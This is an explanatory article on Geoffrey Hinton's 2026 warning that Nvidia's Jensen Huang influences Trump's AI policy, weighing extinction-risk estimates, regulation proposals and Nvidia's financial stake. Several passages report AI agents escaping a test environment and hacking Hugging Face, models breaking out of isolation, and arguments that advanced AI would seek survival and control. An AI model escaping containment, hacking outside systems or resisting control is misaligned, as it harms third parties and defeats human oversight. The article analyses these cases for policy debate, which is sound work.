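# Geoffrey Hinton's September 2026 warning about Jensen Huang's influence on Trump's AI policy

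## What did Hinton say about Huang and Trump?

In September 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, "has Trump's ears". Huang rejects the most serious warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), and Hinton was concerned that Huang's direct access to President Donald Trump could let him steer the US government away from slowing the technology down.

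On 22 September, the Bollywood-music station CINA Radio published a copy of NDTV's written summary of the interview, titled *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* (2026). The summary in that copy is two sentences long, and neither sentence contains the phrase about Trump. NDTV wrote that Hinton had warned of "serious and potentially fatal consequences" if nobody checks AI development in time, and that he had called out Huang, "essentially calling him a profiteer". The word "essentially" shows that NDTV was paraphrasing, so Hinton may have said something milder or more exact. The headline quotes Hinton comparing AI to a tiger cub kept as a pet. The summary comes without a transcript, so it doesn't show what question prompted the remark about Trump or what Hinton said next.

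By itself, the phrase "has Trump's ear" means only that Huang can reach Trump and that Trump will listen. Most of the dispute is about whether Trump then does anything differently.

### Hinton, Huang and Trump

Hinton is British-Canadian and holds an emeritus post at the University of Toronto. His work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, earned him a share of the 2024 physics Nobel, and journalists often call him the "godfather" of AI. He retired from Google in 2023 to talk freely about AI's risks, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Crazy’ Tech Strategy*. He also disagreed with the administration on issues other than AI. In June 2026, he talked to Scientific American about how politics was undermining American science.

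Huang co-founded and runs Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to train frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. In a July interview for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he said he wants Washington to stop letting "science fiction" about AI shape policy. Axios described him as influential with the Trump administration two months before Hinton spoke to NDTV.

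On 14 September, a week before the NDTV summary appeared, President Trump phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and dismissed the dangers of AI as a "hoax" in front of the audience, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

### What slowing AI could mean

"Slowing AI" here means any measure that delays the arrival of the most advanced AI systems. Hinton has asked for less than a full stop, although people often take the phrase to mean one.

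Hinton himself proposes an approval process for frontier models. In an interview with the podcaster Nayeema Raza on 6 October 2026, which the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) wrote up as *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he argued that developers should have to show that a model is safe and submit to an independent evaluation before releasing it, much as a drug company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before selling a new medicine. He also said that AI development will not stop, and that the risks are no reason to refuse to use the technology, because it is already too valuable in science, medicine and education. His proposal would delay releases as a side effect, since a lab that has to gather evidence and wait for an independent evaluation will release its model later than one that relies on its own tests. The length of the delay would depend on how much evidence the regulator wants,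 and a lenient regulator might cause hardly any.

A rule of this kind has a gap because it applies only when a model is released. A lab could still train a stronger model and use it internally, including to help build the next one. Hinton seems aware of this problem. He told Raza that governments may have only a year or two left to prepare if models keep improving quickly and begin to help develop their successors. A government that wanted to delay that process would have to regulate training itself or the computing power that training needs.

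Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed a moratorium on new data centres in December 2025, when he appeared on the same programme as Hinton, CNN's *State of the Union* (2025). He wanted to "slow this thing down", more because of jobs, electricity bills and the power of billionaires than because AI might escape control. Whatever the reason for it, a moratorium would delay larger training runs, because labs train frontier models on chips in data centres. It would also directly reduce Nvidia's sales, whereas safety tests before release would affect them only indirectly. Huang may therefore not have the same stake in every policy that would slow AI.

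Some proposals are borderline cases under the definition. On 13 October Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter calling for an international body to set standards for containing any model capable of hacking and to record each failure. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reported the letter alongside Hinton's later remarks on Huang. Recording failures would not slow any lab down, but a containment standard would if labs had to meet it before continuing.

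The US government can regulate these companies because they are American. Congress could pass a law requiring tests of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. US export controls already limit where Nvidia can sell its most advanced chips, by requiring a licence for sales to certain countries or buyers. The federal government can also prevent regulation by overriding or blocking state laws, which is called preemption. Jake Tapper, the host of the CNN programme, told Sanders in that December broadcast that the president had just blocked the states from regulating AI.

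A president has some control over most of these measures. He signs or vetoes bills and directs the agencies that write and enforce the rules, and any agreement with China would go through him. He cannot order Chinese labs to slow down, which is why opponents of a slowdown often bring up China; Trump suggested on the September call that the push to slow AI might be a Chinese scheme. Congress can also pass a law over a president's veto if two-thirds of each chamber agree. Hinton had attended a closed-door briefing for US senators shortly before he talked to Raza. He said he came away slightly more optimistic, but pointed out that the senators who attend such meetings are the ones who already worry about AI.

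### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Hinton has been warning about AI since 2023, but by September 2026 people inside the industry were issuing warnings too. The Associated Press reported that these new warnings had revived the old debate over whether advanced AI could escape human control (*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, The New Indian Express, 14 September 2026). One of those who spoke up was a whistleblower from Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models. Huang acknowledged the whistleblower's courage on stage the same day, and then said that the panic was creating a false choice.

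Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company also trains frontier models, backed the call. Kennedy (2026) recalled in November, in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that Channel 4 News in Britain had covered their support. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing for safety rules in Washington, according to The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026). The three men could easily support a slowdown in general while disagreeing about who would have to wait, for how long, and whether the government or the companies would decide. Safety rules are a more definite request, and closer to the approval process that Hinton described in October.

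Competing AI companies might ask for this because a lab that slows down alone loses ground, so a lab that takes the danger seriously needs a rule that binds everybody. A less flattering explanation is that rules can favor the companies already in front, and talk of terrible power makes a product sound impressive. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, raised the suspicion that Amodei, Altman and Musk had self-serving reasons, but argued that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Huang is open to similar suspicion because his company earns more when labs buy more chips, a motive that NDTV's word "profiteer" points to.

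By the time Hinton spoke to NDTV, the industry had split. Several of the people building frontier models said publicly that they wanted to go slower. Huang, who sold them their chips, disagreed and was telling audiences that predictions of human extinction within a few years were irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). Trump sided with Huang. Two days before the NDTV summary came out, The News International reported that Trump "increasingly echoes" Huang. It also reported that experts thought Huang had disproportionate influence on him, more than other executives who had courted the president, such as Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon.

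Hinton was repeating what newspapers had already reported. His expertise in neural networks gives him no special knowledge of who can persuade the president. His remark is good evidence of what he fears, but it adds little to the public reports about Huang's standing with Trump. Evidence of that standing has to come from what Huang, Trump and their officials have said and done.

Huang's best-known attack on Hinton ("All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions") came in an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. He was attacking Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The newspaper released the interview on 23 September, as the Korean daily Segye Ilbo reported in 송 (2026), *젠슨 황, AI 종말론 경고한 ‘AI 대부’에 “그런 예측 좀 그만하라”*. That was a day after NDTV's summary, so Hinton's charge was not a reply to that attack. (A Bosnian report of 13 October, Federalna's *Kum umjetne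 inteligencije* (2026), puts Huang's comments in the previous week, which is too late.) Hinton could have been answering one of Huang's many earlier remarks. He answered the Klein interview three weeks later, in the Guardian.

### The earlier charge against the tech lobby

Hinton had accused the industry of swaying Trump once before. On 28 December 2025, Tapper asked him on CNN what the government should do about AI. Hinton said it should at the very least make big companies test their chatbots properly before releasing them, and gave the example of chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. According to CNN's rush transcript, he added that "the tech lobby would rather have no regulations" and that it seemed to "have got to Trump on that". He said Trump was therefore trying to prevent any regulation, "which I think is crazy".

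Hinton did not criticise Huang in that interview. When Tapper read out Huang's statement that AI was the "single most impactful technology of our time", Hinton agreed with it. Asked a little later whether Silicon Valley's chief executives took the risks seriously, he discussed OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic but did not mention Nvidia. He thought that OpenAI had drifted from safety towards profit, that Meta had always cared more about profit, and that Anthropic was probably the most concerned with safety, though it was also trying to make money.

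In December 2025 Hinton had pointed to the tech lobby's influence on Trump, but nine months later he pointed to Huang's, probably because the lobby had split. In December it made sense to treat the tech industry as a bloc that wanted no rules. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for some, and Musk was backing the call to slow down. Sanders had said on the same CNN programme that Musk gave more than $270 million to help elect Trump, so Musk's change of side should have mattered a good deal if money alone determined influence over Trump. Hinton may have named Huang because he was the most prominent person still telling Trump that AI should have no rules. That is an inference from the dates, and Hinton may have had other reasons.

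Hinton's subject had also changed. On CNN he discussed regulation in general and gave the example of a harm that chatbots were already doing. His NDTV remark was about the speed of AI development and future dangers. A government could easily address existing harms and ignore future ones, for instance by requiring tests to protect children from chatbots without regulating how frontier models are trained.

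Naming one person makes the charge easier to check. Nobody can say exactly what "the tech lobby" told Trump or when, but traces of Huang's calls and visits, his public statements and Nvidia's sales can be compared with the government's decisions and their dates. Naming him also makes the charge easier to get wrong. If Trump turned against safety rules because of the lobby as a whole, other advisers or his own long-standing dislike of regulation, only the CNN version would be correct.

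### Three claims in one remark

Hinton's warning is sound only if Huang has unusual access to Trump, his advice about the risks of AI is bad or self-interested, and his access changes what the government does. These claims require different kinds of evidence, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the others.

When Hinton says that Huang "has Trump's ears", he explicitly claims only that Huang has access, meaning that he can reach Trump directly and be heard. This is also the least contested part of Hinton's claim. In the Associated Press article *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump* (Boak, 2026), Huang says that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night". It is unclear how unusual this access is, since many rich executives have courted the administration.

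The claim about advice contains two accusations that people often confuse, that Huang is wrong about the risks and that he says what suits Nvidia. Someone can be right or wrong about the risks whether or not he has money at stake. NDTV's paraphrase is about money, but in the following weeks Hinton mostly disagreed with Huang about whether the danger is real. That question is within Hinton's field, unlike the question of access, but his authority doesn't settle it because experts in the field disagree with one another.

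The claim about effect is the hardest to establish, because showing that Huang had influence, and not just access, requires a decision that would have gone differently without him. Agreement between Huang and Trump does not show this, as the September phone call illustrates. The News International presented Trump as echoing Huang, but in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO takes call from Trump on stage* (2026), Huang agrees with Trump and credits him with having seen through the complexities of the issue. The call would have sounded much the same whether Huang had persuaded Trump, Trump had persuaded Huang, or they had reached the same view separately.

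In his later Guardian interview, on 13 October, Hinton called Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" who understands "almost nothing" about AI. International Business Times UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) also reported his criticism of Trump's opposition to government safeguards. If Hinton is right about how little Trump understands, the president would depend heavily on whoever explains AI to him, and an adviser who calls at the right moment could matter a lot. But Hinton plainly despises Trump, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources before accepting that Huang is that adviser.

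Hinton used the word "could" because he was worried about what Huang's access might do, and that worry can be reasonable even if nothing has happened yet. Trump's past decisions on AI can still help show whether it is justified. Hinton has good grounds for concern if those decisions have moved towards Huang's advice despite pressure in other directions. But if Trump was always going to refuse to slow AI, Huang has been giving him reasons for something he had already decided.

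## What does Huang tell Washington about AI risk, and how does Hinton answer?

Trump's phone calls with Huang are private, but Huang probably makes much the same case to him that he has made in public since the spring. In March, after Nvidia's developer conference, he spoke to Stratechery for *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*. In it he expressed frustration with "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, and with their influence in Washington. Hinton, who is on the side Huang was criticizing, complained about Huang's access to the president six months later.

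### Huang's case

Huang addressed policymakers most directly in July. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he called it "complete nonsense" that AI would end humanity, and said the same of the idea that it would destroy half of American jobs. He wanted officials to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, and not to restrict the technology because of scenarios that had not happened. When Axios asked whether he feared that the administration could overcorrect, he said yes. He thought the greater danger was that frightened workers and companies would avoid AI and the country would become less competitive. (He also suspected some companies of wanting rules that suited them.)

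Waiting for a harm before restricting its cause is sensible when a society can survive the first case and learn from it, but Hinton thinks an AI takeover would be different. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," he told the Guardian in October, as Constantin reported.

In September Huang told CBS News that there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, reported that Huang wanted governments to rely on existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasted the forecast with his advice a few weeks earlier that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible, because one is advice to a lab in trouble and the other is a forecast. Within a week of the CBS interview, Huang repeated the advice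 in much stronger terms.

In an interview, Ezra Klein asked Huang about an incident at OpenAI involving agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. The agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), Huang saw two engineering problems. The first was containment, which requires testers to isolate agents properly. The second was alignment, which he described as telling the software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. He said a lab that can't control its product should not ship it, and if labs can't contain even their experiments, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down".

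Huang also supported independent safety auditors. *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview, reports that he compared them to financial auditors (冷眸, 2026). He said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, or checking that a design works as intended, while most AI labs put 80% into making their models more capable. He expected the labs to reverse that ratio and thought the computing power they use for evaluation could grow tenfold.

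Roach (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, reported that Huang does not oppose regulation. According to 董, in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, he objects to companies seeking exemptions from liability because they can't control their technology. Klein had brought up a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees said that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. The companies could agree to slow down together, but competitors who jointly hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. 董 wrote that Huang was baffled that companies would want exemptions from both antitrust and product liability law before they could control their own speed, and said such a request was new to him. In his view, nobody is forcing them to ship anything, and the threat of civil and perhaps criminal liability should be enough to stop them.

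Liability is a reasonable answer to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where a victim can sue and a company can pay, but a poor one to the worst case. No company could pay for a catastrophe that cost many times its assets, and after an extinction nobody could sue. The comparison with financial auditors also fits poorly with Huang's preference for existing law, because audits are mandatory for listed companies. If safety audits were voluntary, the AI labs that most needed them might decline, and a law requiring the audits would be a new AI rule.

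Huang therefore accepts that labs have lost control of experiments and that outsiders should check their work, but he rejects the argument that this loss of control could lead to human extinction. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* that he called fears about AI's threat to human existence a "distraction".

### The tiger cub

Hinton was comparing AI to a tiger cub well before the NDTV interview. Nolan reported the comparison in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, after Hinton appeared on CBS in April 2025. A cub is safe to live with because it is weak, so its good behaviour shows little about what it will do as an adult. If the owner waits for the first attack before acting, the tiger will by then be stronger than he is and he won't be able to control it. He should therefore worry now, unless he has good reason to be sure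 that the tiger won't turn on him.

To apply this to AI, Hinton needs to claim that AI will become superintelligent, meaning that it will outperform the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. He also needs to claim that such a system would have goals that conflict with human control. In Fortune (2025), he predicted that a superintelligence would have a strong desire to survive and to gain more control. The usual argument is that a system can't finish its task if somebody switches it off, and that more control helps with almost any task, so a system could come to seek survival and control without being asked to.

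Huang attacked this idea on Klein's programme. He said AI has no willpower, only electrical power, and pointed out that engineers were using words like "spawn" and "kill" for ordinary computer processes decades ago. He is right that the tiger is misleading in one respect, because tigers evolved to hunt, while engineers choose what to train an AI to do. But Hinton's argument does not depend on AI having willpower. Huang himself told Klein that an agent optimises for its objective and will naturally look for the most direct route if its developers have specified the objective badly. A very capable system that did this could be dangerous whether or not it wanted anything in the human sense.

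Hinton does not think AI's nature is fixed, either. He has proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct, because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The proposal makes sense only if developers can shape what AI wants. On this point, he and Huang differ mostly about how hard the work is and what happens if it fails. Huang expects engineers to find and fix faults, as they do with other products. Hinton doubts they will get the chance once the system is smarter than they are.

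### Where 10% and 0% come from

Hinton's best-known estimate of extinction risk is a 10% to 20% chance that AI kills all or nearly all people within three decades. He gave it on BBC Radio 4 in December 2024, citing the speed of development, according to Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024). He also said that people have never had to manage anything smarter than themselves, and that next to AI they would be like three-year-olds. Fortune (2026) still reported the same range this August.

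These are reasons to worry, but they don't give a probability, as Hinton admits. He told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). On 21 October, eight days after the Guardian interview, the headline of *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him giving a much lower figure, a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". He may have meant a narrower outcome or a shorter period, or the quotation may be wrong. If he did change his mind that much in eight days, his estimate is even less reliable than he told CNN.

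One way to judge how reasonable a guess is is to break the tiger cub argument into steps. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives within thirty years, a 50% chance that it then tries to take control, a 50% chance that people fail to stop it, and a 50% chance that the takeover kills nearly everyone. Multiplying these gives 10%. A more hopeful person who puts the same steps at 50%, 30%, 30% and 30% gets about 1.4%. So two people who disagree moderately at each step can reach totals that differ sevenfold. All of these inputs are invented, and nobody has good data for any of them.

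Hinton's range is on the high side among researchers, though far from the extreme. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates as high as 99.99%, from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade and says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Impact AI's newsletter *Introducing the first AI-native CRM* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction within a hundred years, with an average of 14.4% and a median of 5%. The average is so much higher because some respondents gave very high answers.

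Huang told Klein that the 10% is "not grounded on science", and that coming from a scientist doesn't make it scientific. That is fair, but it applies to 0% as well. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* describes a scientist who did justify a number close to zero. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Hans Bethe calculated that the explosion almost certainly could not set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe could work this out from known physics. There is no comparable theory of what a machine smarter than people would do, so Huang can't rule out catastrophe as Bethe did.

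Huang has a better argument if he sticks to 2030. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, and 2030 is close. But Huang also told Klein that AI is already helping to improve its successors and that this cycle is speeding up. The faster it goes, the less anyone can infer about 2030's systems from those of 2026. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more exact would be a guess. Huang may mostly agree and be rounding the chance down for a television audience.

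The disagreement also looks larger than it is because the time periods differ. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over thirty years, the chance of catastrophe in the first four years is about 1.4%, and a 20% risk gives about 2.9%. Hinton may expect more of the danger to come early, since he told the Guardian that people have only a couple of years to adapt. Even so, his usual estimate doesn't imply a high chance of disaster by 2030.

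### The predictions that failed

Huang told Klein that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, and gave radiology as his example. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they do within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals still want radiologists. Huang's explanation is that reading scans is a task software can take over, while the purpose of the job is to find out what is wrong with the patient. Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly and got the timing wrong.

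Nine days before the interview came out, Huang had given a longer list at the All-In Summit, the conference where Trump phoned him. Only the radiology forecast on it is recognisably Hinton's. 龙 (2026) reported in *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠* that Huang also mentioned forecasts that AI would write 90% of code within six to twelve months and that half of entry-level jobs would disappear within six to nine months. He added the warnings that GPT-2 and Llama 3 were too dangerous to release. The jobs forecast resembles one that Amodei gave Axios in May 2025, but Amodei allowed one to five years, and that period has not run out. Huang was more careful about the code forecast on Klein's programme, where he rejected the conclusion that nobody would need software engineers but did not dispute the 90%.

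The list is decent evidence that people who build AI overestimate how quickly it will change workplaces. Habits, regulations and customers slow adoption in hospitals and offices, and Hinton's mistake about radiologists was largely a failure to account for them. Extinction risk depends on other things, such as how capable the systems become and whether anyone can control them. On those questions, Hinton has not always erred in the direction Huang suggests. Nolan reported Hinton saying that AI had developed even faster than he originally expected.

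Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against results in the usual way either. If Hinton's estimate of 10% over thirty years is correct and the risk is spread evenly over that period, humanity had a better than 99% chance of surviving the two years since he gave it. Both he and Huang would therefore have expected humanity to survive this long.

Hinton answered in the Guardian that he had not predicted anything specific and was only pointing to a serious risk. He said that you wouldn't board a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. This is a good reply to the charge of a bad record, but a person who predicts nothing specific can't be shown wrong. That is part of what annoys Huang, who told Klein that people should be "evidence based". Hinton did make one claim that can be checked, which is that rogue agents that learn to talk to each other now exist, though people dismissed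 them as science fiction a few years ago. The Hugging Face attack supports him on that. It doesn't show whether such agents will eventually escape for good, and Huang can cite the same attack as an example of a fault that engineers can diagnose.

The bus is a weaker comparison than the tiger cub, partly because crash rates come from counting crashes, unlike estimates of AI risk. A passenger can also easily stay off a bus, whereas people who distrust AI will live with the consequences of other people's decision to build it. Hinton thinks AI development will not stop, so he isn't really telling anyone to stay off the bus. The approval process he wants is more like a roadworthiness test.

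### Models that never ship

Huang had said that a lab shouldn't release a product it can't control. Klein's best objection was that OpenAI had not released its agents. They did their damage during testing, so Huang's rule would not have prevented it.

Huang replied that the lab should find the root cause, fix it and improve its procedures. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026), he would close labs only if they said "There is no way to contain our experiments." His rule for unreleased models therefore depends on an admission that no lab is likely to make. After almost any failure, engineers can honestly say that they've found the bug and are working on it. They may be right, or the next model may escape another way. Huang largely leaves the company to judge whether it can contain its experiments, and the company has money and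 years of work at stake.

At the All-In Summit, Huang was even more relaxed about work inside a lab, saying that a company can let AI improve itself internally if it evaluates and tests the result before release. But a model with access to the internet or the lab's own computers can do harm before its release. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and some had been hard to contain in internal tests, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

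The scientists' letter that Hinton signed in October addresses this gap more directly than his own proposal for approval before release. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) counted 420 signatories from more than thirty countries and reported that the letter followed several cases in which advanced models had escaped isolation and compromised outside systems. Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, reported that the scientists want labs to deny internet access by default to models capable of hacking. Labs would have to do this during testing, even for models they never planned to sell.

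Reports differ on how much power the signatories would give the new international body. Reuters uses "enforce" in its headline, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), while CNN Chile and Constantin describe a body that would set standards and record failures. If the body could only record failures, it would have to rely on governments or public embarrassment to make labs change.

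Huang would probably agree with much of this. He told Klein that containment and isolation were the urgent problems, that a system shouldn't interact with the outside world until it is ready, and that the United States and China need to cooperate on AI safety. He and Hinton want similar precautions for models that can hack, but they disagree about whether a lab should be able to decide for itself when its precautions are sufficient.

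### When a delay is worth its cost

Huang and Hinton don't need an exact probability of extinction to have a view about slowing AI, but the probability matters, as do the stakes and the harm from waiting. If a government could delay frontier AI by one year, the expected number of lives saved would be the chance of extinction without the delay, times the share of that risk the delay removes, times the roughly eight billion people alive. This example assumes the delay would also cause one million deaths, because new medicines would arrive later. That number and the shares in this table are made up.

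| Chance of extinction without the delay | Expected lives saved if the delay removes a tenth of the risk | Expected lives saved if it removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 million | 16 million |
| 10% | 80 million | 8 million |
| 1% | 8 million | 800,000 |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | 80,000 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the delay removes a tenth of the risk, it is justified even at the loss of a million lives whenever the chance of extinction is above 0.125%. Hinton's estimate could therefore be ten times too high, or he could mean the 1% in the El País headline, and he would still have a case. Huang's case requires either a chance of extinction very near zero or a delay that does much more harm. If the delay led to a hundred million deaths, the chance of extinction would have to exceed 12.5% to justify it, which rules out the lowest quarter of Hinton's usual range, from 10% to 12.5%. Huang's warnings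 about frightened workers and lost competitiveness are claims about this harm, though he has not put a figure on it.

Huang could fairly object that this argument depends almost entirely on the size of the stakes. With eight billion lives at risk, even a probability too small to estimate can justify an expensive policy, and the same reasoning would apply to any imaginable disaster. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, such as the containment failures, before relying on the argument. The objection is weaker, though, when many of the people building the technology put the risk at several per cent.

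The share of the risk that a delay would remove is as uncertain as the probability, but gets much less attention. A year's delay might remove almost none of the risk if labs kept training stronger models in private, or if the delay were American and Chinese labs ignored it. It could remove a good deal if labs spent the year on testing and containment. Huang proposes something close to this when he talks about labs moving most of their effort from capability to verification. A lab that did this without hiring more people or buying more chips would finish its next frontier model later, so his advice could itself slow AI down.

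## Does Nvidia's interest in fast AI development discredit Huang's advice?

NDTV wrote that Hinton was "essentially calling him a profiteer". The word implies both that Huang makes a lot of money from AI and that this is why he plays down its dangers. Nvidia's accounts can't establish Huang's motive, but they show how much his company has to lose if governments slow AI down.

### How much Nvidia earns from AI

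Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the revenue, about 93%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so about three-quarters of its revenue was left after the cost of making its products.

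Huang no longer ran Nvidia when these results came out. Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's CEO* that he resigned as chief executive on 12 November, after news reports of extramarital affairs. He still ran the company when Hinton spoke to NDTV, and he may still have a financial interest in it, since founders usually keep a lot of their shares.

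Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from a few very large buyers. Hyperscale customers, the companies with the biggest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of the October quarter's revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Three direct customers accounted for 44% of revenue in the six months to July, according to Nvidia's filing for the previous quarter, which opencapital.sh reproduces. Some direct customers build servers for other companies, so this figure doesn't show who uses the chips. Nvidia also estimated in the filing that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. The filing doesn't name the company there, but OpenAI describes itself in those words.

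Nvidia also invests in its own customers. It put $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in nine months, and an analyst warned that this left it "double exposed" if the boom slows (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). In a downturn, Nvidia would sell fewer chips, and its shares in the companies that buy them would lose value too. Gains on equity investments, most of them on paper, made up about a sixth of Nvidia's pre-tax profit in the first half of its financial year, based on figures in the July filing.

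Nvidia has also backed the labs whose leaders now want to slow down. It said in a joint announcement with Microsoft and Anthropic on 18 November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for OpenAI at a planned data-centre campus in Ohio. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia may have to pay or take over the lease. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions. So Nvidia would have a reason to worry about any policy that hurt OpenAI's income, even one that had nothing to do with chips.

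### What a 10% fall in sales would cost

Nvidia's data-centre revenue over the past four quarters gives a rough idea of what a slowdown could cost it.

| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | $62.3 billion |
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion |
| Four quarters together | about $334 billion |

If these sales had been 10% lower, Nvidia would have lost about $33 billion in revenue. At a gross margin of 75%, that is about $25 billion of profit before tax, assuming Nvidia could have avoided the cost of making the unsold chips. At the October quarter's rate of sales, a 10% drop would reduce revenue by about $43 billion a year and profit by $32 billion.

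Nvidia could easily survive losing $25 billion, which is well under half of what it earned in the October quarter alone. The damage could be larger, though. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers had risen to $390 billion by November, according to secwatch.observer, and it might have to pay for some parts it no longer needed. Investors have also priced in more growth, so a policy that merely slowed sales growth could cost shareholders far more than a year's lost profit.

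In the July filing, Nvidia warned investors that restrictions on AI could "delay or halt deployment of new systems using our products". Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Nvidia expects such restrictions or thinks they would cost it much. But it makes it hard to argue that the company has no stake in whether AI is restricted.

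Nvidia's financial interest is in how much computing power people buy, which usually goes together with how fast AI improves but doesn't have to. A cap on the size of training runs would hurt Nvidia directly. A rule that made labs test their models much more thoroughly might even help it, because testing also takes computing power, and Huang expects labs to do much more testing. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to want other companies' models contained, because it has announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, which OpenAI's escaped agents hacked. An official should therefore be more suspicious of Huang's advice about limits on computing power than of his advice about testing.

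### What a conflict of interest shows

Huang's claim that there is a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030 is evidence of safety only if he would be less likely to say it if the danger were real. A conflict of interest can weaken that evidence by making an adviser more likely to call AI safe even when it is dangerous. Suppose a listener starts out thinking that safety and danger are equally likely, and that an adviser with no stake would call AI safe 90% of the time if it is safe and 30% of the time if it is dangerous. Hearing this adviser call AI safe should make the listener 75% confident that it is. If an adviser who sells the chips would call AI safe 95% of the time if it is safe and 80% of the time if it is dangerous, the same statement from him should make the listener only about 54% confident.

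These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the right ones for Huang, but in both cases the listener ends up above 50%. Huang's stake can make his assurance nearly worthless as evidence of safety without making it evidence of danger. So it is also a mistake to conclude that AI must be dangerous because a chip seller calls it safe.

Listeners can check an argument, unlike an assurance. Hospitals still want radiologists, regardless of who points it out, and liability law would be just as weak a protection against catastrophe if someone with no Nvidia shares had proposed relying on it. Nvidia's finances don't help anyone decide whether either argument is right.

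Still, checking Huang's arguments one by one isn't enough, because he chooses which ones to make. He could give the president an accurate list of failed predictions about AI but leave out the cases where AI developed faster than experts expected. The president would then have a wrong impression without having heard anything false. He can correct for this by also consulting someone with a motive to find what Huang left out.

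All of this could be true even if Huang believes what he says. People who have spent decades building something tend to think well of it, and a person who expected AI to kill everyone would probably not want to run the company that sells the chips. His sincerity wouldn't help an official much, because a sincere adviser can be as wrong as a dishonest one. If he is sincere, "profiteer" is a poor description of him, and Hinton's warning doesn't depend on that label.

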